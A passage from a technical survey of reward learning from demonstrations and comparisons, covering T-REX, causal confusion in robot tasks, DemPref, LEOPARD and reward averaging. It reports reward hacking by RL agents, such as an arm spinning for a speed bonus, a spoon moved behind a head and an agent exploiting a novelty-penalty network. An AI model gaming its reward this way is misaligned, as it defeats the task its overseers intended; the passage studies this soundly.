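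Ranking one more run can help. If a person places the hiding run below the worst demonstration, then 10,000a must be less than 100a + b, so 9,900 steps of survival must be worth less than one coin, and skilled play always scores higher than hiding. Brown, Coleman and colleagues did the equivalent in Seaquest with one 3,000-step recording of the inactive agent, and the agent's predicted reward fell from 2,472 to −322. In Breakout they added one recording of the inactive agent, ranked worst, and one of an agent that scored 401, ranked best. The inactive agent's predicted reward fell from 41 to −5, and the cautious estimate for the high-scoring agent rose from −370 to 289.

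These are large corrections for one or two rankings, but somebody first had to think of an agent that does nothing. The researchers also used the corrected rewards only to rescore existing policies, and an agent trained on those rewards might have found another loophole. In the coin game, the extra ranking sets an upper limit on the reward for survival but no lower limit. With a at −0.02 and b at 3, the demonstrations still total 1, 2 and 4, and hiding totals −200. If a level then has only one coin for every 200 steps, each coin adds 3 but the steps to reach it subtract 4, so the runner scores highest by dying at once.

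### Accurate reward models that trained bad policies

Episode length is one of many features that can stand in for quality. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for others in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

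The researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of the actions of an agent trained on the true reward with random ones, which gave runs of widely varying quality. A simulated teacher compared all 52,326 pairs of the 324 runs, which closely resembles ranking demonstrations. In Reacher, the researchers also tried the kind of data T-REX used, recorded at different stages of an agent's training, and the results were similar or worse.

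| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning succeeded in finding behaviour with a high learned reward, but it was the wrong behaviour. Tien and colleagues used each of the three reward models to score two agents, one trained on that model and one trained on the true reward. Every model gave the higher score to the agent trained on it. In Feeding, for example, that agent scored 277 and the other scored 124.

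In Feeding, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. Suppose one reward increases as the spoon gets closer to the mouth, and another increases as the spoon moves toward the back of the head. Both are higher when the spoon is 2 cm in front of the mouth than when it is 10 cm in front. They differ only once the spoon passes the mouth, where the first reward falls and the second keeps rising. The reward model learned something like the second, and the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

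The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the model gave a small bonus for speed. A spinning arm moves much faster than anything in that data, so its speed bonus outweighed the reward for touching the target. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

Held-out accuracy did not reveal these errors because the held-out runs came from the same source as the training runs, and few if any of them showed a spoon behind a head. The comparisons were all correct, so the problem was missing cases in the data.

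### What helped and what did not

More comparisons helped only sometimes. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but in Itch Scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10% while the average true reward fell. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, more comparisons produced a reward that ranked policies roughly correctly. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

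Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on. The scratching robot improved sharply once the reward model had an input recording whether a scratch had occurred. Both remedies require someone to know in advance what matters in the task.

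The reward model also needs access to the information the judge uses. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate dropped from 97% to 4%. The agent did not need that information to do the task, since it succeeded 99% of the time without it when trained on the true reward.

Labelling errors did more harm than expected from the accuracy figures. In one experiment, fewer than 3% of labels were wrong, yet adding comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make the agent worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5% accuracy. Larger networks did not reliably help.

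Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the agent close to the training data. They trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted a penalty for it from the reward. The agent exploited errors in that network too, and performance got worse.

They then collected fresh comparisons over 50 rounds. In each round, they took 10 new runs from the latest agent, had the simulated teacher compare them with each other and with the older runs, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. The reward model still predicted comparisons accurately, but the agent still performed poorly. Although the researchers call this experiment preliminary, it is further evidence that fresh feedback does not always fix a bad reward.

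Which of two learned rewards looks better can depend on where they are tested. EPIC measures the distance between two rewards and is 0 when they are equivalent. For Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training runs than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the behaviour of trained agents (0.164 against 0.130). Calculating EPIC requires the true reward, which real applications lack, but a person can still watch what the trained agent does.

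### Work since 2024

Researchers continue to build on T-REX. In *TROFI* (2025), a person ranks only some of the recordings, and the T-REX reward is used to label the rest so that an agent can learn from all of them. LEOPARD, a 2025 method from a different group (Brown and colleagues), also accepts partial rankings of demonstrations. D-REX, from members of the T-REX team, needs no human rankings. It adds increasing amounts of noise to a policy that imitates the demonstrator, on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions that assumption for complex tasks and points out that both T-REX and D-REX train agents on a fixed reward that can fail in situations missing from the demonstrations.

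*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this criticism. It constructs a finite dataset for a one-step choice problem in which every reward that best fits the T-REX objective falls short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount. Better training of the reward model cannot help here, because the best possible fit is itself wrong. The same example applies to D-REX, but it is artificial and does not establish how often real rankings have this flaw.

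*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls errors like those in Feeding and Reacher "reward confusion". It relates them to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that learns from people's reasons for preferring one run as well as from their choices. It reduced this kind of confusion significantly compared with existing methods. In the coin game, the reason "it collected more coins" would separate coins from survival without anyone having to imagine a runner hiding in a corner. A reason like that could not have corrected the Feeding reward so easily, because "the spoon got closer to the mouth" is true of every good run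 and is consistent with measuring closeness by signed position.

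## How did poor demonstrations mislead robots that then asked for comparisons?

DemPref uses only 15 to 25 comparisons from a person, while the Atari agents received thousands, so there are few answers to correct errors from the demonstrations. In simulations from 2019, a single demonstration sped up learning in all three tasks, but on a simulated robot arm three demonstrations gave worse results than one. When 15 people taught a physical arm, many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone did not reach for the goal. The researchers blamed clumsy demonstrations. However, DemPref's published formula for interpreting demonstrations also leaves out a term, and without it even a perfect demonstration can count as evidence for the wrong reward.

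### What the robot believes and what it asks

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which Bıyık and colleagues extended. In both versions, the designer chooses the features and the robot learns their weights. For Fetch, a robot with a seven-jointed arm, the features were the averages of the gripper's distance to the goal, its height above the table and its distance to a box in the way. In the simulations, the true weights were −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9, so the arm lost reward for staying far from the goal or high above the table and gained reward for keeping clear of the box.

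At the start, the robot considers every direction of the weights equally likely. Once the demonstrations have shifted that belief, it generates pairs of trajectories for the person to compare. In the 2019 version it looks for the pair that maximises

the smaller of: average of [1 − P(person picks A)] and average of [1 − P(person picks B)]

The averages are taken over the robot's current belief. A high value means that either answer would rule out many candidate rewards, so the robot prefers questions whose answers it cannot predict.

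DemPref has separate rationality coefficients (β) for demonstrations and comparisons. Palan and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, so a difference in reward counts 50 times as much in a comparison as in a demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues mostly used 0.02 and 1, the same ratio, so the method already assumes that demonstrations are unreliable.

### One demonstration or three

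Palan and colleagues tested the method in Fetch and two other simulated tasks. In Driver, a car has to travel safely down a highway, and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The robot received zero, one or three demonstrations and then asked a simulated teacher 25 questions. The researchers ran each condition eight times. They measured success by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights in the robot's belief. Alignment is 1 when the robot has found the right direction and about 0 when it has no information about it.

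| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration to match one demonstration and 10 questions | Three demonstrations compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | Better, but only during the first 10 questions |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | Better |
| Fetch | 20 | Worse, though still better than none |

(The figures of 30 and 35 exceed the 25 questions that both papers give as the length of a run. Neither paper explains the difference.)

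Palan and colleagues attribute the Fetch result to poor demonstrations. A seven-jointed arm is harder to control than a car or a lander, and several poor demonstrations concentrate the robot's belief farther from the true reward. But the demonstrations in these simulations came from a program, not a person. The program searched for the controls that would earn the most true reward, so the demonstrations could be poor only if the search failed to find good controls. Such a failure is plausible for an arm, but the paper does not report how well the demonstrations scored. With eight runs per condition, some of the gap could also be due to chance.

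### What a misleading start costs

Natural logarithms of odds, whose unit is the nat, make it easy to add up evidence from the two sources. One nat multiplies the odds by 2.72. Say the robot is choosing between the right reward and one wrong reward, and each poor demonstration adds 2 nats for the wrong one. The person then answers questions, giving the answer that fits the right reward with probability 0.8. Under the wrong reward, that answer would have a probability of only 0.2. Each such answer returns ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 nats, and each of the remaining answers takes the same amount away:

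average gain per answer = 0.8 · 1.39 − 0.2 · 1.39 = 0.83 nats

The table shows how many answers the robot needs on average, rounded up.

| Poor demonstrations | Starting odds for the wrong reward | Answers to break even | Answers to be 95% sure of the right reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 8 | 11 |

In this example, unlike on Fetch, even one poor demonstration is worse than none. The Fetch demonstrations were probably right about some features and wrong about others. A similar case would be a robot that has three separate things to learn, one for each feature, and asks about one at a time. Each demonstration adds 2 nats in favor of the right answer on two of them and 2 nats in favor of the wrong answer on the third. To be 95% sure of all three, the robot needs 12 answers without demonstrations, 10 after one demonstration and 11 after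 three, which is the same order as in the experiment.

The third demonstration doesn't help with the two features that the robot already has right, but it adds to the error in the other one. The best number of demonstrations depends on how confident the robot has to be. At 90% confidence, three demonstrations are worse than none, because the robot then needs 10 answers instead of 9. At 99%, three are the best option, because the robot needs much more evidence about every feature.

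Misleading demonstrations can also affect what the robot asks. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the 2019 rule for choosing questions with one based on information gain, the number of bits the robot expects to learn from an answer. With the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the robot expects to learn 0.28 bits from a question about an open issue. If one poor demonstration has tilted its belief to 7.4 to 1, it expects to learn only 0.12 bits from the same question. After three, it expects only 0.003 bits, so it will ask about almost anything else first. It neglects the question that could correct it because it is confident of the answer. Neither paper measured how often this happened.

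A lower β for demonstrations would reduce the harm from poor ones. If β were a fifth as large, each poor demonstration in the example would add 0.4 nats, and the robot would break even after two answers instead of eight. Good demonstrations would also count for a fifth as much. Palan and colleagues used the same β in every task, although they considered the Fetch demonstrations worse than the others.

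*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for estimating the rationality parameter β from real data for each type of feedback. It finds that overestimating people's rationality can severely damage the learned reward. When people act very suboptimally, comparisons become more informative than demonstrations, even if both have the same β. For a person who struggles with the controls, it may therefore be better to replace the second and third demonstrations with comparison questions.

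### Questions that taught the robot nothing

The example assumes that every question is useful, but the 2019 rule often produced questions that were not. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories is one of the best possible questions under that rule, which selects questions whose answers are hard to predict. The person has to pick at random, so each answer has a probability of one half under every reward. The answer is therefore as unpredictable as possible, but it doesn't change the robot's belief.

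A comparison can be useless even when its two trajectories differ. The Stanford AI Lab's account of DemPref gives an example from the Fetch task in which neither trajectory resembled what the person wanted. People find it hard to answer such questions consistently, and their answers can mislead the robot further. If half the questions provide no information, the robot needs about 15 questions instead of 8 to make up for three poor demonstrations.

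Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the person's uncertainty from the robot's:

expected information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

For two identical trajectories, both terms are one bit, so the difference is zero. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks with 100 runs each, and information gain led to significantly faster learning in all four. In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical Fetch robot, participants also found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

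The experiment with zero, one and three demonstrations used the 2019 rule in both papers, not the improved one. The new rule might have shortened the recovery on Fetch by asking better questions, or it might have avoided asking about the feature that the demonstrations had got wrong.

### Fifteen people and a robot that would not reach

Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch robot to move its gripper as close as possible to a goal while keeping it low and avoiding a box. Each participant used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other, DemPref, used one demonstration and 15 questions. The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward and performed the task in a new layout.

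Participants significantly favoured DemPref when asked which robot did the task better (p = 0.02), and the result was the same when they were asked which system they would rather use again. Many had struggled with the controls. According to the Stanford AI Lab, even a participant with extensive experience of controlling robots gave a very jerky demonstration that stopped short of the goal.

Robots trained on demonstrations alone did worse than the researchers had expected, and in many cases the arm made no attempt to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that several learned rewards put too much weight on avoiding the box. In one of the two test layouts, the box stood closer to the robot than it had during training, and the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

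A reward can work in one layout and fail in another. Suppose the reward puts a weight of 1 on the average distance to the goal, and reaching the goal reduces that distance by 0.6. Passing the box on the way reduces the gripper's average distance to the box by 0.1 in the training layout and by 0.3 in the test layout.

| Weight on distance to the box | Net value of reaching, training layout | Net value of reaching, test layout |
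|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

In the simulated task, the ratio of the true weight for the box to the true weight for the goal is 1.5. If the robot learns twice that ratio, the arm still reaches the goal in training, so a person watching it there would see nothing wrong. In the test layout, the arm would earn more reward under the doubled ratio by staying put.

The Stanford AI Lab account attributes this behaviour to low-quality demonstrations. The paper describes it as overfitting to the training layout and says that more varied layouts and better features should help. Both explanations could be right. A clumsy operator may keep the arm far from the box to be safe. But even five skilful demonstrations in the same layout would provide little information about how close to the box the arm may go when it has no other way to reach the goal.

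DemPref's questions could address that gap. In one question, which the researchers recorded on video, one trajectory clearly moved the arm toward the goal and the other moved it away. An answer to that question corrects the mistake the demonstration-only robots made.

The researchers chose five demonstrations for one system and one demonstration plus 15 questions for DemPref because the two had performed about equally well with a simulated teacher. The clear difference with real participants therefore suggests that people's demonstrations fell further short of the simulated teacher's than their answers did. The study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations, but no participant trained a robot with comparisons alone, so it doesn't show whether the single demonstration helped or hurt DemPref.

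Participants also didn't rate DemPref as easier to use (p = 0.30). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for all 15, and several people complained about the wait. One participant found the questions hard to understand.

### A missing term in the starting belief

Poor demonstrations may not fully explain why the robots were misled. DemPref's printed formula omits the normalising sum of the Boltzmann-rational model, which runs over everything the person could have done. Omitting it can change which reward the robot infers, because the sum usually depends on the reward weights. Some weights give nearly all behaviour a high total reward.

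The mug task shows what can go wrong. The owner can put the mug down 1, 2 or 3 hand-widths from the keyboard, wants it as close as possible, and demonstrates a distance of 1. The robot starts with two equally likely rewards, the distance ("farther is better") and minus the distance ("closer is better"), and β is 1.

| How the robot measures distance | Belief without the sum | Belief with the sum |
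|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 7.4 to 1 for "farther" | 7.4 to 1 for "closer" |
| −1, 0 or 1 (the same distances minus 2) | 7.4 to 1 for "closer" | 7.4 to 1 for "closer" |

Without the sum, the robot compares a reward of 1 under "farther" with a reward of −1 under "closer" and concludes that the owner wants the mug far away. The sum would account for the two places she passed up that were better under "farther". Her demonstration was perfect, yet it added 2 nats of evidence for the wrong reward, as much as a poor demonstration did in the earlier example. Three such demonstrations would produce odds of 403 to 1 for the wrong reward.

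Subtracting 2 from every distance solves the problem here, because the options are then symmetric around zero and the sum is the same for both rewards. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) more generally consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights of length 1. They conclude that a robot can ignore the sum only if the feature totals of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero.

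That condition is slightly too strict. The alternatives' features only need to be distributed the same way in every direction, so trajectories spread evenly through a solid ball would also work. Hoegerman and Losey note that real tasks rarely come close to this. In one of their examples, guiding an arm low over a table produces feature totals near zero, while lifting and turning it produces large ones. DemPref also lets the length of the weight vector vary. Even with symmetric features, leaving out the sum would therefore make long weight vectors seem too likely, although it would not favour any direction.

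Comparisons don't have this problem, since they depend only on the difference between two totals. The person's answers can therefore correct an error that the missing sum introduced, but this takes as many questions as correcting any other misleading start. Fitting demonstrations and comparisons together would avoid those questions only if the joint fit restored the sum.

Hoegerman and Losey demonstrate the error with a robot that has to learn whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically. At every angle, the reward for "horizontal" is low and the reward for "vertical" is close to zero. With their formulas and β at 1, a person who holds the cup exactly horizontal should leave the robot 95% sure of "horizontal". Without the sum, the robot is only 3% sure. A higher β makes this worse because it magnifies the difference between the two rewards.

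The next experiment simulated 100 people in each of three tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. Each simulated person gave three demonstrations that followed the Boltzmann-rational model exactly. The robot that ignored the sum had the largest error in every task, for both noisy and consistent demonstrators.

Several approximations do better. A robot can estimate the sum from randomly sampled trajectories, which works well for noisy demonstrators, or replace it with the single best trajectory, which works well for nearly perfect ones. Hoegerman and Losey recommend a method that avoids calculating the sum. Whenever the robot considers a new set of weights, it generates a trajectory that a person with those weights might have shown, and includes that trajectory in the calculation so that the unknown sums cancel. This method gave the smallest error in all three tasks, but it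 took 20% longer than the approximations on the cup example.

### Did the missing term affect DemPref?

Hoegerman and Losey list the DemPref paper, which Losey wrote with Bıyık and others, among the methods that may not account for the sum. They did not rerun DemPref, so they do not show whether omitting the sum changed its results.

The pattern on Fetch fits the suspicion. All three features are distances or heights, which are never negative when measured directly, so without the sum any demonstration would push all three weights upward. That is right for the distance to the box but wrong for the distance to the goal, whose true weight is −0.6. A demonstration that averages 0.2 metres from the goal, 0.1 metres above the table and 0.4 metres from the box would pull the robot's belief in a direction whose alignment with the true weights is 0.41. This is much better than the 0 of a robot that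 knows nothing, even though it rewards the arm for staying away from the goal. Further demonstrations would reinforce the error, however good they were. If the demonstration-only robots used the same formula, this bias would also explain why they put too much weight on the box and too little on the goal.

There are two reasons for doubt. With β at 0.1 and features in metres, the demonstration above would have almost no effect, because the weights it favoured most would be only 1.1 times as likely as those it favoured least. The actual demonstrations had a large effect, so the features must have been on a larger scale. A program that rescales features may also centre them. Palan and colleagues describe the features only in words and do not give their scale.

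The other reason is that in a later experiment on four tasks, including Fetch, Bıyık and colleagues mention that adding more nearly perfect demonstrations tended to improve alignment. If the formula had turned good demonstrations into evidence for the wrong reward, adding more should have reduced alignment. This evidence is weak, because they give no figures and may have scaled the features differently from the 2019 study. The omission is an error in the published formula and may have caused the Fetch result. Running the same demonstrations with and without the sum could test whether it did.

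### Keeping the demonstration among the options

Palan and colleagues developed a partial remedy called Iterated Correction. After using the demonstration to form its starting belief, the robot shows the demonstration again next to two new trajectories and asks the person to rank all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question. This gives the person at least one sensible option to judge, which helps with the useless questions described above.

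Comparing new trajectories with the demonstration also lets the person reject it. If they rank a new trajectory above their own clumsy demonstration, the robot learns that the demonstration was not what they wanted. Comparisons have a β of 5, so a wrong reward that scores the demonstration one point above the preferred trajectory loses about 5 nats from that one judgment. The original error stays in the robot's starting belief, but the person can outweigh it directly through comparisons.

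To test the remedy, the researchers generated 100 demonstrations each for Driver and Lunar Lander and picked the best and the worst. The table shows how many questions the ordinary method needed to match 10 questions with Iterated Correction.

| Task | With the worst demonstration | With the best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Far more than 25 | About 20 |
| Lunar Lander | About 20 | About 15 (not statistically significant) |

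The remedy helped most when the demonstration was poor. Palan and colleagues suggest that the robot can easily find something better than a bad demonstration, whereas trajectories that improve on a good one resemble it closely. Because the algorithm looks for varied options, it is unlikely to generate such similar trajectories.

Some of the gain may come from the ranking rather than from the demonstration. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking can convey up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two. If the ordinary method in the table used pairs, as it normally does, it received less information per question. In a separate experiment without demonstrations, ranking three options taught the robot as much as picking the best of five. The researchers did not test Iterated Correction on Fetch, the one task where extra demonstrations had done harm, or in the study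 with 15 people.

### Should demonstrations come first?

Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations should come before questions. Their proof relies on the fact that people choose what to demonstrate, so a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, while the robot can adapt its questions to what it already knows.

Take an owner whose wishes about speed and route are unknown, with one bit to learn about each. A demonstration reveals the speed, and the robot may ask one question. If the demonstration comes first, the robot asks about the route and learns both bits. If the question comes first, the robot may ask about speed, and the demonstration will then only repeat the answer. In general terms:

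information in the demonstrations + information in questions chosen afterwards ≥ information in the demonstrations + further information in questions chosen beforehand

This follows directly for a single question, because the robot picks the best question given what the demonstrations have taught it. The proof needs another step for a series, because the robot picks each question as if it were the last, and a series of individually best questions is not always the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that they have no such guarantee for information gain, so the theorem is less secure for 15 questions than for one.

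Their experiment supports giving the demonstration first, but the advantage is small. They ran four simulated tasks 100 times each with 15 questions and one demonstration, which the robot received either before or after the questions. Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, although the gap was especially small on Fetch. Leaving out the demonstration made a much larger difference, particularly during the first few questions.

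In that experiment, the demonstration was the trajectory with the highest true reward in a stored set of 500,000 questions. The researchers raised β for it to 0.2, ten times their usual value, because no human error could have affected it. They did not test starting with poor demonstrations, which might do harm.

The theorem assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and measures information by the robot's own beliefs, so a robot that becomes certain of the wrong reward has still gained information. If the model were correct, a third demonstration could not be expected to leave the robot knowing less. The worse result on Fetch was therefore either chance or a sign of an error in the model, whether in the value of β, the missing sum or the description of the demonstrator. Drivers who want an autonomous car to be more cautious than they are violate the assumption in another way, because their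 demonstrations accurately show driving they do not want the car to copy.

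## Do later ways of combining the two sources avoid these failures?

Later methods avoid some of these failures. They fit one reward to demonstrations and comparisons at the same time, so the agent is less likely to lose what it learned from one source while it trains on the other. In simulation, one such method did much better than the older approach of training on demonstrations first and comparisons second. But in several tasks, agents that learned from both sources still did worse than agents that learned from demonstrations alone. In a 2026 experiment, one bad demonstration outweighed hundreds of other pieces of feedback.

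### LEOPARD

LEOPARD, a 2025 method by Brown and colleagues, turns all feedback into rankings. A comparison ranks one clip above another. A separate ranking places good demonstrations above everything the agent has done. If someone has ordered the demonstrations by quality, the ranking includes that order. Negative demonstrations, which show behaviour to avoid, go below the agent's behaviour.

The reward model treats each item i as a choice that a person made from a set containing i and everything ranked below it:

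P(i) = exp(β · R(i)) / [exp(β · R(i)) + Σ exp(β · R(k))]

The sum runs over the items k below i. A comparison has only one such item, so the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the reward to maximize the product of these probabilities, with a penalty for jumps from one step to the next.

Suppose a person demonstrates a mediocre way of carrying the mug, B, and a good way, C, and ranks C above B. So far the agent has only managed A, which is worse than both. LEOPARD multiplies the probability of choosing C from all three by the probability of choosing B over A. A simpler formula would only ask how likely the person is to pick either demonstration rather than A:

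[exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))] / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))]

With rewards of 0 for A, −2 for B and 5 for C, the simpler formula gives 99%, so the model fits well even though it scores B below A. If the agent has to pass through something like B to reach C, it will lose reward on the way and may stay at A. With β at 1, LEOPARD assigns a probability of only 12% to choosing B over A. This adds 2.1 to the loss, so training corrects the order.

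Brown and colleagues prove that once LEOPARD's loss falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, every ranked pair is in the right order. They also show that the simpler formula raises a demonstration's reward more strongly if the model already gives it a higher reward. Random initial differences between the demonstrations' rewards therefore grow.

### When the agent overtakes the demonstrator

The proof guarantees that the reward agrees with the rankings, which helps only if the rankings are right. The assumption that good demonstrations are always better than the agent's behaviour fails once the agent outperforms its demonstrator, as agents did in Enduro.

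In a simple example, a runner's only goal is speed, and the reward model is a single weight w multiplied by speed. The demonstration has a speed of 5. The table shows the weight that best fits the demonstration ranking as the agent's faster runs are added to the data, with β = 1 and no smoothing penalty.

| Speeds of the agent's runs | Best-fitting weight on speed |
|---|---|
| 3 | Positive, the larger the better |
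| 3 and 7 | 0 |
| 3, 7 and 8 | −0.20 |

At first, the model correctly learns from the demonstration that speed is good. Once the agent has a run at 7, the evidence for and against speed cancels out, and after the run at 8 the model penalises speed. If a person also prefers 8 to 7 and 7 to 3, these comparisons raise the best weight on speed to 0.24. The agent then keeps trying to run faster, but its reward for doing so is weaker than the comparisons alone would have produced.

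A neural network can also fit both sets of rankings by rewarding some feature that distinguishes the demonstrations from the agent's runs, such as the demonstrator's posture. Brown and colleagues mention that demonstrations usually look quite different from the agent's behaviour, which makes them easy for the reward model to separate. Automatic labels may have caused the same problem in Breakout.

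LEOPARD's comparisons can't correct the assumption directly. Both clips come from the agent's own behaviour, so people can't rate the agent's run above the demonstration. In DemPref's Iterated Correction they can, because it shows them their own demonstration next to new trajectories.

Brown and colleagues do not discuss what happens when the agent outperforms the demonstrator, but they did encounter the reverse problem. LEOPARD would normally rank the agent's attempts above negative demonstrations, but in a gridworld called Cliff Walking, the agent's early attempts could be just as bad. For that task, the researchers ranked the negative demonstrations only against the good ones. A similar exception for good demonstrations would require someone to notice that the agent had outperformed them.

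Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) relies on a weaker assumption. The method alters the person's trajectory slightly and trains the reward model to score the original above the altered versions. That ranking can still be correct if an agent finds a completely different and better solution. However, if the person's hand shook, a slightly smoother trajectory may be better than the original, which would make the ranking wrong. Brown and colleagues object that the approach ignores how much better a demonstration is than most other behaviour, and that generating the altered trajectories depends on properties specific to robots.

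### How LEOPARD performed

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on Cliff Walking and three other simulated tasks: running (Half Cheetah), walking (Ant) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). They trained 16 agents per condition. A simulated teacher answered the comparisons with the errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and agents trained on the true reward provided the demonstrations.

One rival method fitted a reward to the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and then adjusted it with comparisons. The other was Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP), which Taranovic and colleagues published in 2022. In adversarial imitation, a network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and the agent receives reward for behaviour that the network classifies as a demonstration. AILP adds a loss for comparisons. Brown and colleagues used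 AILP's loss functions but left out its initial exploration phase and its rule for choosing which comparisons to request, which could have lowered its scores.

The table shows the average true score at the end of training. For the rival methods, it shows the best result for each task across several training settings.

| Method | Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
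| LEOPARD | Both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD | Demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD | Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| AILP | Both | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| AILP | Demonstrations | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, then comparisons | Both | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

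With both demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD scored higher than the rival methods in all four tasks. But those methods were weak baselines in this setting, since they usually did better with demonstrations alone. In Ant, inverse reinforcement learning scored 1,780 from demonstrations alone and −766 when comparisons followed. In Cliff Walking, it scored higher from demonstrations alone than LEOPARD did from both sources.

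The runs that combined both sources received half as many demonstrations and half as many comparisons as the runs that used either source alone. The drop in Ant could therefore come from having fewer demonstrations or from the comparisons overwriting what the demonstrations had taught, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The same uncertainty affects LEOPARD's results. Demonstrations alone did best in Lunar Lander and Ant, but this may only mean that the comparisons were less useful than the demonstrations they replaced. The difference in Ant is also smaller than its standard error (370 against about 510), while the difference in Lunar Lander is 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive. Combining the sources gave higher scores in Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but those gains were within one standard error. The experiment does not establish that LEOPARD learns more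 from the combination than from demonstrations alone.

Negative demonstrations, which came from agents trained to minimise the true reward, did clearer damage. When they replaced half of the good demonstrations, the score fell from 5,020 to 2,870 in Half Cheetah and from 3,000 to 754 in Ant, but rose from 580 to 883 in Cliff Walking. Negative demonstrations probably help most when there is a specific mistake to avoid, such as stepping off a cliff. A demonstration of running backward at full speed shows much less about how to run forward, because most other bad gaits look nothing like it.

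Brown and colleagues write that the full mixture of comparisons, good demonstrations and negative demonstrations scored highest in Cliff Walking, but its score in their table is 514, well below the 883 for the two kinds of demonstrations without comparisons. The Cliff Walking averages also leave out runs in which the agent fell off the cliff so often that its score dropped below −3,000. This rule excluded 2 of the 16 LEOPARD runs with both sources and 15 of the 64 runs of inverse reinforcement learning followed by comparisons.

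### Averaging rewards

A simpler option is to train a separate reward model on each source and average their scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tried this with six kinds of simulated feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, numerical ratings, corrections (improved versions of something the agent did), scores for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between those groups. The researchers put the rewards on a common scale, averaged them and trained an agent on the average, keeping the reward models fixed.

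In Half Cheetah, the average matched the best single source. In Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, it did no better than the typical single source and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to reward models with lower estimated uncertainty did not remove the problem. If one model scores a step at 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and another scores it at −0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, weighting each score by the inverse of its uncertainty gives 0.67. That result is useful only if the less uncertain model is right.

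One bad source can lower the average. In early trials on Half Cheetah, every pair of sources that excluded corrections produced a better agent than either source alone. Corrections did worst on their own, and combinations that included them scored lower. The researchers could identify the weak source because they knew the true score. Someone who didn't know the true score would have to guess which source to leave out.

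Averaging two rewards can also give bad results even when each works well alone. The rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections followed the true reward less closely than the others did, yet the one learned from demonstrations still produced nearly expert behaviour in Humanoid, a simulated walking task. Such a reward works because it leads the agent to one good solution. If another reward leads to a different solution, their average may favour a compromise that is worse than both, much as the average of two sets of weights favoured a flight for Alice that neither set favoured alone.

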